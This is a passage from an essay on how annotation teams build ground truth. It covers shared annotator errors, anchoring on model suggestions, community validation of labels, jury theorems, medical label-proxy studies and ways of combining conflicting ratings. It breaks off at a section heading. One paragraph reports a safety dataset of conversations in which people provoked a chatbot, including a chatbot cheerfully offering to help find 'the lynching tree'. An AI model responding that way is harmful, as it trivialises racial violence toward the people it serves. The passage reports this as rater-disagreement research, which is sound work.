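By their own description, strong evidence for individual truths would be a large variance for labellers and pairs and a small one for items. Here, items account for about four times as much variance as pairs, and the person who wrote the label accounts for very little. The largest source of variance is the person judging, which could mean only that some people are stricter about explanations than others. Four people is also a very small sample for estimating how much people differ.

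A second analysis counted errors directly. When an error was defined as a departure from the group's consensus, annotators had nine times the odds of making one on an ambiguous item, and the chance of an error rose from roughly 6 per cent to 35 per cent. Sentence length and the number of shared words made almost no difference. But Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the result partly restates that people depart from the consensus more often where the consensus is weaker. They acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations and does not show that ambiguity causes error.

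The pattern reversed when an error instead meant that annotators rejected their own earlier answer, with the odds of an error about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators mostly stood by their readings even where others disagreed, which is better evidence for individual truths than the variances are.

The test is less informative about momentary noise, because nobody labelled the same item afresh on two occasions. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label twice, once taking its explanation into account and once ignoring it, and treated the two scores as repeated trials. Variation between two scoring rules is a poor substitute for variation in an annotator's judgment from one occasion to another.

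Even with these weaknesses, the method could help a team avoid choosing the wrong remedy. If most of the variation comes from the items, clearer instructions or better photographs may help. If it comes from people, the team should find out who they are and why they differ before deciding whether to average their answers or preserve the disagreement.

### The error that everyone shares

The method cannot reveal whether the team chose the right construct. To see why, subtract inspector k's response to a street from inspector i's:

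(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ) − (μⱼ + βⱼ + ρₖ + σₖⱼₜ) = ρᵢ − ρₖ + σᵢⱼₜ − σₖⱼₜ

Everything the inspectors have in common cancels out. If the crack rule makes both of them underrate the danger of a sloping street by the same amount, that error is part of βⱼ and cancels out along with the truth, so their labels would look the same if the street really were safe.

Adding more annotators who make the same error would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Allowing for individual truths would not help either, unless at least one annotator sees the street differently. Chew and colleagues took the consensus as the shared truth, so an error that every annotator made would count as correct.

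Chew and colleagues raise a similar doubt about patterns of agreement between particular annotators. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, and a disagreement may separate experts from novices. They call their diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation. Detecting an error that annotators share requires evidence that does not depend on the rule they share, such as a measurement of the slope or the experience of someone who has tried to cross it in a wheelchair.

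### How teams make ground truth

Annotators can come to share an error in many ways. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It groups the papers by theme, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also openly criticizes the idea that each item has a single right label.

The first step is recruitment, and teams often choose annotators for their speed, their past accuracy and how rarely they disagree with others, as if annotators were interchangeable. But the review cites research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. Credentials don't guarantee accuracy either. Academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. Equipment requirements also exclude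 people, because many tasks need a desktop computer and about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Of the 346 studies, 252 focused on the Global North and 35 on the Global South.

Guidelines then limit what the chosen annotators can express, as the merging of concepts in Montréal did. Annotators also make many small decisions that the guidelines don't cover, such as how to crop an image or what to do with a near miss, and teams rarely document them. Munir and colleagues recommend that annotators help write the guidelines and log these decisions. A log would let an outsider find when slope dropped out of the city's definition of danger.

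Paid annotators who may lose their fee for an unusual answer have a reason to guess what the client wants. The review describes annotators in the Global South who suppress their own cultural judgments to do so. Their labels will agree more, but only because they are all guessing the same client's opinion. The review also cites a study in which volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers, though unpaid work limits who can take part.

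Finally, the team reduces several answers to one, usually by majority vote. If four inspectors on foot call a slope sound and a fifth in a wheelchair calls it dangerous, the team will record it as "sound". Anyone who later downloads the dataset will be unable to tell that the only person able to test the slope objected. A team can also raise its agreement score by removing annotators who often dissent, which might remove the fifth inspector.

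Munir and colleagues want teams to treat such disagreement as a signal, which some of it is, but some comes from mistakes. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, separates disagreement that better design can reduce, such as that caused by poor images or overlapping categories, from disagreement that follows people's social position and will remain however good the instructions are. Sirotkina adds that many cases contain both.

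### When a machine proposes the label

Increasingly, a model proposes a label and a human annotator confirms or corrects it. Munir and colleagues list 26 papers under this theme and warn of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five crowdworkers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

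Only 40 per cent of the themes GPT-4 suggested received majority support from annotators who worked without seeing the suggestions. Among annotators who saw them, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent, whether or not the screen disclosed that they came from AI. All five annotators endorsed 8 per cent of the suggestions when they worked unaided and 38 per cent when the screen highlighted the suggestions for them. The suggestions did not save time, but annotators who saw them felt more confident.

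Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 using each set of majority labels as ground truth. Their measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The community's apparent views also differed between the two sets. Unaided annotators identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 4 quotations, and those who had seen text suggestions identified it in 19.

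The annotators may have been right to accept some of these suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people who labelled large batches of text were usually correct when they applied a label, but they often missed about half of the cases where it belonged. A language model found some of the cases they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not tell whether the suggestions helped annotators or unduly influenced them. They also used crowdworkers and models that are now old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but annotators might check its suggestions less carefully.

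Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had an answer key. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, with deliberate errors, and told participants that they came from an AI. Participants caught 82 per cent of the misprints and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 per cent of the figures that were in the right place but broke the rules for what counts as an emission. The study used just ten tables, so that last rate depends on very few examples. It is still worrying, because suggestions that misapply a definition are the most likely to change what a label measures.

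A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more incorrect suggestions, although fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one.

Beck and colleagues also note that earlier studies often judged machine-assisted labels by annotator agreement, which can overstate quality if the annotators all saw the same suggestion. In terms of Chew's model, a suggestion that sways everyone equally adds another shared error, which cancels out when a team compares annotators.

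*WhoSaidIt* describes a simple precaution, which is to reveal the model's answer only after annotators have recorded their own. This keeps their judgments independent, and the team can still use the model to find omissions. For image labels, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a statistical method that corrects the votes afterwards for people's tendency to confirm a proposed category. Neither method would have helped the two inspectors, who worked without a machine and whose shared error came from the city's instructions.

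## Whether community input can validate a label

A wheelchair user who tried to cross the 16 sloping streets would have found the danger that both inspectors missed. So the pavement city might show its grades to a panel of Riverside's residents before it trains another model. If the panel objects to a grade, the city has an obvious reason to look again. If the panel accepts the grades, the city will be tempted to announce that residents have validated its data. That announcement relies on an argument with four premises:

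1. The label stands for a construct, here danger to pedestrians.
2. The people affected have evidence about the construct that the developers lack, or a right to help define it.
3. The process obtains their judgment without distorting it.
4. Their answer could have led the team to change the label.

If all four hold, a label that residents review and don't challenge has better support than it had before. How much better depends on how much more often they object to wrong labels than to right ones. Suppose the city has 1,000 grades, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong, and residents object to 60 per cent of the wrong grades and 10 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 750 unchallenged grades, of which 630, or 84 per cent, are right. If residents objected to 10 per cent of both kinds, perhaps because the city gave them too little time to judge each street, only 70 per cent of the unchallenged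 grades would be right, the same share as before the review.

A second panel with the same skill but different blind spots would raise the figure from 84 to 92 per cent. If it missed exactly the same wrong grades as the first, the figure would stay at 84, regardless of the panel's size.

People choose what "dangerous" means, but once they decide that it covers slopes that tip wheelchairs, their agreement doesn't determine whether a particular slope tips them. Some scholars would dispute that labels stand for anything beyond agreement. *Discipline and Label* (2024) calls ground truth "essentially a construct of human consensus", and Munir and colleagues call it an artifact that people manufacture through a series of choices. But if labels recorded only consensus, a label that everyone accepted could never be wrong, and nobody would need to validate it.

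### Four questions to put to a community

Whether residents' answers can validate a label also depends on what the city asks them.

| Question | Pavement example | What residents contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that others can check | Is this slope steeper than five degrees? | Evidence, which a measurement can overrule |
| A person's own experience | Does crossing here frighten you? | Evidence that is hard to overrule |
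| The meaning of a contested concept | Does a slope count as dangerous if it frightens people but tips nobody? | Part of the definition |
| Whether to make the prediction at all | Should software rank streets for repair? | A claim to authority |

The city can measure a street's slope with a spirit level, and it should normally trust that measurement over residents who call a level street steep. But instruments can also be wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, which has caused systematic racial bias in the readings. If a patient is breathless but the reading is normal, the doctor has a reason to check the device.

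A frightened person may misremember or exaggerate her fear, but she usually knows more about it than other people do, and no instrument can show that she isn't frightened. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) treats this kind of lived experience as a form of expertise, but with limits, since it would be unreasonable to have people without medical training label medical data. It also warns that hired annotators interpret messages on the recipient's behalf and often read them differently than the recipient would. A system that learns from their labels will then reproduce their reading instead of the recipient's.

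Alexandrova and Fabian, who study the measurement of wellbeing, point out that contested terms such as "vulnerability" and "quality of care" both describe and evaluate, so nobody can define them without a value judgment. They argue that, especially in public policy, the responsible way to make that judgment is through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research, rather than treating the term as purely technical or leaving the judgment to researchers. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, and people who had experienced financial hardship. Together they produced a theory of thriving, which the charity now uses in its internal work and campaigns. According to *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy*, the main motive for using the method was to gain knowledge, with no prior commitment to challenging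 the status quo.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues the opposite view and offers a useful test for which measurement choices are value-laden. A choice is value-laden only if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit fails the test because it has no such consequences, while deciding whether frightening slopes are dangerous meets both conditions.

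An objection to letting each community define its own measure is that this could make the results impossible to compare. If Riverside measures fear and Hillside counts falls, the city can't tell which district has more dangerous streets. Alexandrova and Fabian could reply that a process including everyone would settle on one definition for both districts, though one district might dislike it. In either case, the residents' agreement helps define what a valid label must capture, but it doesn't show that the inspectors' existing labels capture it.

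A score also cannot settle whether to make a prediction at all. Parents might accept that poverty predicts reports to a child-welfare agency and still reject a system that counts it against them. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) want health care researchers to ask communities before deployment, "We can build this, but should we?" They argue that communities have irreplaceable knowledge of benefit, harm and acceptable risk, and that they should have real authority over evaluation criteria and deployment.

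A community's knowledge about a system and its authority over that system need separate arguments. Residents may have the right to refuse a system because they will live with the consequences, even if they are mistaken about its error rate. Another group might estimate the error rate perfectly but have no right to decide whether the system is used. If Riverside's residents vote to keep the pavement model, the vote gives the city permission to use it but little evidence that the model's labels are right.

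### When people misreport their own condition

Self-reports are often wrong, which is a problem for the claim that affected people have useful evidence. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared survey answers about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the answers substantially understated both conditions. This is unsurprising for hypertension, since most people can't feel it.

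Underreporting is a bigger problem because some groups underreport more than others. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and death rates suggest that wealthier people are healthier. Reported illness also differs sharply between states. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, people in Kerala reported 294 illnesses per 1,000 population in 2018, compared with 79 in India as a whole.

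Kerala, a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen, had both India's highest rate of reported illness and its longest life expectancy. Sen suggested that people with more education and better access to doctors are more likely to recognise that they are ill. Some of the difference is probably real, since a population that lives longer has more chronic disease. Still, a model that used these reports as labels for medical need would direct money to Kerala and away from states where people die younger.

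There is a good reply, but only for some kinds of question. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a well-known 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, which found that people's ratings of their own health usually improved predictions of who would die. Onur and Velamuri also accept self-reports as reasonable measures of overall health. People seem to notice fatigue, weakness and decline, even if they can't name a disease that causes no symptoms. Likewise, a city should ask residents where they nearly fell, but have an engineer determine why the slab moved.

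Comparisons between groups remain risky even with good questions. Riverside residents who have walked on broken pavement for twenty years may stop noticing it and so report fewer dangers than Hillside residents.

### Standpoint theory and testimonial injustice

Standpoint theorists give a more general reason to expect affected people to know things that developers don't. They argue that a person's social position affects what they can easily learn, and that people with little power can be better placed to learn some things. Nancy Hartsock developed a feminist version of the theory in 1983 from Marx's account of what workers can understand about capitalism. In "Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology" (1992), Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because members of a dominant group rarely notice the assumptions they share. She called the result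 "strong objectivity" because researchers would have to examine their own assumptions as well as their data.

The pavement inspectors fit this account well. They walk to work and have no reason to think about slope, whereas a wheelchair user has to plan routes around it. She also has to know what walkers take for granted, because the city built its streets for them. Most standpoint theorists add that people have to work for such insight by reflecting on their situation, often with others who share it.

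Critics have asked how one position can be less distorted than another if every position is partial, which Louise Antony called the "bias paradox". For labels, at least, the city can test this by measuring a street's slope and comparing it with the wheelchair user's claim. If her claims are correct more often than the inspectors' are, her position has an advantage on that subject, and nobody has to assume it in advance.

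Susan Hekman objected in 1997 that women differ too much to share a single standpoint, and the same is true of disabled people, even on one street. A kerb that drops flush with the road helps someone in a wheelchair but removes the edge that a blind neighbour finds with a cane. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò points out in "Being-in-the-Room Privilege" (2020) that the members of a marginalised group invited to meetings are often its most advantaged. Deferring to them can feel respectful while leaving out the people with the worst problems.

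Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains how a team might overlook good evidence it already has. She calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. This probably happens in medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites a substantial body of psychological research on how physicians perceive Black patients differently, including how much pain they think those patients can tolerate. A doctor who trusts an X-ray over a Black patient's account may be influenced by prejudice as well as evidence.

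Fricker's main remedy is for listeners to learn to correct for their prejudice. Elizabeth Anderson replied in 2012 that individual virtue is not enough, because institutions can cause the same injustice through their ordinary rules. Her point applies to labelling, since an inspector can listen carefully to a wheelchair user and still have nowhere on the form to record slope.

Neither theory implies that affected people are always right. A listener can dismiss a claim unfairly even when it is false. Correcting the injustice means giving the claim the weight it would have had from someone else, and then checking it where possible.

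### Getting an undistorted answer

Residents who know that calling a street dangerous brings a repair crew have a reason to exaggerate. If everyone on a street calls it dangerous whatever its condition, their answers carry no information. The city can reduce the temptation by asking for details, such as where people have fallen in the past year, and by asking separately which repairs they want first. It can also include some streets it has already measured to see who exaggerates. A works department with a small budget also has a reason to misreport, by calling a damaged street sound.

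Anchoring is easier to prevent, because residents, like annotators, can record their own judgment before they see anybody else's.

Selection is harder to deal with. Sirotkina observes that combining annotators' answers into one label favours the largest group among them, and a review panel has the same problem. If the city can't reach some of the people affected, it should at least limit its claim. Ten able-bodied walkers who accept a grade give some support to the claim that the street is safe for walkers, but almost none to the claim that it is safe for everyone.

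Validation can also become circular. If the same residents define "dangerous", grade the streets and then approve the grades, their approval mostly shows that they are consistent. Some circularity is harmless when the concept is contested, because people who have explained what they mean by a word are the right people to say whether the examples match. But it defeats the purpose of validating a checkable fact. At Te Hiku Media, the language specialists who verify the training transcripts also judge the model's output. They have the skill to do both jobs well, but Māori speakers who had never seen the transcripts would be a more independent test.

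The requirement that an answer could have changed the label can fail in two ways. Residents who see only a score can't object to a particular grade, so their silence isn't evidence. If they can object but the city won't act, their silence may still be some evidence, but it will be weaker each year as people learn that objecting is useless. Many people in Riverside stopped using the council's complaint line for that reason.

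### When majorities amplify error

In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet worked out when adding reviewers makes a group's label more likely to be right. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and their judgments are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority's probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

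For 11 judges, a correct majority means that at least six are right, so the probability is

P = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose the k judges who are right. The same calculation works for any odd number of judges.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
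| 40% | 25% | 2% |

A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If walkers judge a smooth, sloping pavement correctly only 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 11 of them will be right less often than one walker picked at random, and a vote among 101 will almost always be wrong.

The theorem's assumption of independence is also a problem. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove the influences they share, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as including evidence, concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. Suppose fresh tarmac hides a bad slope on a fifth of Riverside's streets, and residents are right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary streets but 30 per cent of the time on these, or 62 per cent overall. As more residents vote, the majority becomes more likely to be right on each ordinary street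 and more likely to be wrong on each street with a hidden slope. In a large vote it will therefore be right on about 80 per cent of the streets, whereas carelessly applying the theorem to the 62 per cent average implies that it will be right on all of them.

Discussion reduces independence, but it can still make the majority more accurate. Suppose a wheelchair user explains the slopes to the 11 walkers, and each of them becomes 70 per cent likely to judge a sloping street correctly. Even if they then all vote the same way, their majority will be right 70 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent when they voted independently before the discussion. This favours co-reasoning over polling when one person has knowledge that the rest lack.

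The theorem also assumes there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. This is easy to accept for the angle of a slope, but philosophers dispute it for moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in politics the problem is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it has no right answer. "Is this street dangerous?" is ambiguous in this way because some residents will answer for themselves and others for their neighbours.

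### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A 2021 medical study tests what evidence from affected people can do. In the United States, knee osteoarthritis causes more pain for Black patients than for others, even when radiologists judge their X-rays to be equally bad. One explanation is that stress or other circumstances outside the knee make the pain worse. Another is that radiologists' grades miss physical damage. Radiologists usually use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

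The computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues used data from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Patients had filled in a questionnaire about each knee, covering activities such as fully straightening it, and their answers gave a pain score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these scores from the X-rays of 2,877 patients, then tested it on the other 1,295. They also trained it to predict radiologists' measurements, to steer it towards medically meaningful features, but the X-ray was its only input.

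In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Pierson and colleagues asked how much of this gap remained when they compared patients with equally severe knee damage, using first the radiologists' measure of severity and then the network's.

| Measure of damage | Remaining gap | Share of gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
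| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 56 per cent, but it is clearly larger than the first. The network's advantage over the grades depended on whose reports became the labels. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the advantage was about half that of networks trained on equally large but more diverse samples.

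Patients' reports here recorded more than dissatisfaction with the grades. Individual differences in how people use a pain scale should mostly act as random noise. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes such random label errors, which increase the data a model needs and can make it look worse than it is, from systematic errors. A network can learn a systematic error in pain reports only if the error correlates with something in the X-ray. The network's success with new patients is therefore evidence that the reports track something visible in the image. Its predictions also identified people whose pain later became severe, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial pain.

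That something might not be knee damage, though. Dartmouth Health describes a later experiment on X-rays from the same collection, in which models "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees contain no such information, so the models must have used accidental clues. One of the researchers told Healthcare in Europe that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, and that an algorithm could learn the year an X-ray was taken.

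Pierson and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. The network still predicted pain when they allowed for race, income and education, and, in a separate check, for weight, recruitment site and the time of the scan. When they trained it on data from four sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the racial gap in pain, against 7 per cent for the radiologists' grades. These checks make a pure shortcut unlikely, though they can't rule out unrecorded clues. The 31 per cent is probably the safer figure for a hospital that wants to use the method.

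Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021): "The pain is in the knee." The study supports this for only part of the gap, more than half of which remained after the adjustment. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in individual pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grades, and Pierson and colleagues couldn't say which features of the knee it was using. Stanford HAI's article also confusingly describes race and income as part of what the algorithm evaluated. If the network had been given patients' race, it could have closed the gap by learning that Black patients report more pain.

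The study gives mixed support to the argument for community validation. It strongly supports the premise that affected people have evidence that experts lack. Doctors had treated the grade as the objective measure and the pain as something to explain away, and the patients' reports helped show that the grade was incomplete. But the patients only supplied data. They did not choose pain as the target, review any grades or decide how anyone would use the model, so the study does not count as participation by Mushkani's definition.

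Participation could still have helped decide which aims the model should serve. Pierson and colleagues estimated that replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 per cent. They called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons decide or what happened to patients afterwards. Some patients might care more about climbing stairs than about pain, or might not want an operation at all, and a pain score can't show which of these preferences should guide the model.

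### Spending mistaken for need

Obermeyer and colleagues did not need reports from patients to expose the flaw in an algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need. Hospitals used the algorithm to find people for a programme that offered extra nursing help and appointments. It scored patients by their predicted medical costs over the coming year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

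The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm looked fair when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

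The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting cost accurately still meant ranking need inaccurately. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

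They also trained new models that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

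Obermeyer and colleagues list reasons why poor or Black patients may receive less care than they need, including transport, childcare, jobs and distrust of doctors. Patients who had skipped appointments for those reasons might have told developers sooner that low spending doesn't mean good health. But no patient could have seen the pattern across nearly 50,000 people, and few would have known that the algorithm existed.

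The doctors' decisions are a reason not to expect too much from people close to the problem. The doctors saw details about each patient and could choose whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

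Bielick and colleagues call the involvement of affected people a "nonnegotiable prerequisite for valid evaluation". The care programme counts against that as a general rule, since an analysis of records clearly showed that its label was bad. But the records were also proxies for health. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, so people who never reached a clinic would have looked healthier than they were. Affected people could have helped to find that gap.

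The records also couldn't show what the programme was for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme meant partly to save money. The combined label that replaced cost still gave it some weight, and the researchers mention no patients in their account of developing that label with the manufacturer.

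## Combining judgments that conflict

Even if patients had helped choose that combined label, they would probably have disagreed about how much weight to give cost. When people give different answers, somebody has to decide how to combine them.

Suppose a newspaper wants a model to hide insulting comments, and ten annotators label the comment "Not bad, for Riverside" beneath a story about school results. The seven from Hillside see no insult, but the three from Riverside do. Whether the comment is labeled an insult depends on how the newspaper combines their answers.

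| Rule | Result | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 10: not an insult | Each annotator counts equally |
| Equal weight for each group | 50%: a tie | Each district counts equally, so one Riverside answer weighs as much as 2.3 Hillside answers |
| Predicted distribution | 30% see an insult | Left open until somebody picks a threshold |
| Jury of 12 with eight Riverside seats | 8 of 12: an insult | The people a comment is about should have the most say |

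Majority vote favours the largest group, so the same comment would count as an insult if the newspaper had hired seven people from Riverside and three from Hillside. Weighting the groups equally removes that problem, but somebody has to choose the groups. If the newspaper grouped its annotators by age, Riverside's view might disappear. Predicting the distribution of judgments preserves the disagreement, but the newspaper still has to decide what share of people must see an insult before it hides a comment. It would hide this one at a threshold of 25 per cent but not at 50 per cent.

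Real groups are rarely unanimous. Suppose one Hillside annotator hears an insult and one Riverside annotator doesn't. The total is still three out of ten, so the majority vote and the distribution stay the same. But weighting the groups equally now gives 40 per cent, the average of 14 and 67 per cent, instead of a tie. The jury would split almost evenly, with 5.9 expected votes out of 12, and its verdict would depend on which individuals got the seats.

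### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the jury as a way for developers to choose openly whose judgments a model follows. The researchers used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, with five people rating each comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 36 per cent of the time.

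Their software learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment from the comment's text and the annotator's past ratings and group memberships. A developer then specifies a jury's makeup, such as six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages. It also shows how often the juries disagreed, and can find the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the verdict.

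A conventional model that gives one answer for everybody missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding only the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories, which accounted for most of the improvement, reduced it to 0.61. The conventional model was less accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65.

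Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Among the 16 whose juries they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the new juries changed 14 per cent of the model's classifications. These results show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The moderators decided the make-up of the juries, and the jurors never saw the comments they "voted" on, so the method shares the weaknesses of other methods that simulate participants. Gordon and colleagues recommend it for "a well-intentioned actor", but someone with worse intentions could use the same software to search for a jury that gives the answer they want.

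### How much groups differ

The choice between these rules matters most when groups answer differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most annotation projects ask three to five people to label each item, but in this study 104 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated every conversation. The researchers had excluded another 19 raters for poor work.

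Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of the conversations, the experts saw a danger that the majority did not, and in 4 per cent it was the other way round. Either side could be wrong, but the gap shows that a majority vote is not a substitute for expert review, even when the crowd is large and varied.

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white raters. They chose this example because the gap was wide. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, ethnicity had no clear effect by itself after they accounted for other traits.

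Some combinations of traits did matter. East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe. Indigenous raters also reacted more strongly to severity than white raters did. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, while white raters' chance changed by 11 points. But only ten Indigenous people took part. Age had a clear effect too, although the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters saw more danger.

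*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 350 conversations to compare how much members of a group agree with each other and with everyone else. It measures agreement on a scale that corrects for chance, as kappa does, with 1 as perfect agreement. If the ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with everyone else is above 1, the group has something of a shared view.

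| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latino and Latina raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The ratio for Black raters could easily be due to chance, and there were only nine white men and nine Asian women. Agreement was notably low throughout, and Asian women agreed with each other less than with people outside their group. In a second dataset, with 4,309 raters in 21 countries, most regions had a more distinct shared view, but agreement within a region never exceeded 0.143. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that this measure may overcorrect for chance when one label is much more common than another, and their other measures showed more agreement.

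In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language with a method that discards small and uncertain effects. In two of them, no annotator characteristic predicted ratings by itself. Combinations of annotator and text characteristics were often more informative. In a third dataset, for example, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But when the researchers split that dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

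They also found a difference in ratings between religious groups that was probably an accident. Comments full of slang and misspellings happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model could easily learn this coincidence as if it were a cultural perspective.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports similarly modest differences for election-related posts. The strongest association, between annotators' political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against assuming that a group's average predicts what any one member will say.

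So the newspaper would have good reason to reserve seats for Riverside when a comment mentions Riverside, but less reason to do so for other comments. Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest spending more of the annotation budget on items where a particular group is likely to differ, such as by having many women from different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women.

A researcher studying public opinion may not need to combine conflicting judgments into one label. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, and it predicts which audiences will view an image more favourably than others. Its predictions preserve differences between audiences that a single score would lose. A newspaper could use similar predictions to find contentious comments, but it would still have to decide whether to hide each one or leave it up.

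### When annotators discuss their answers

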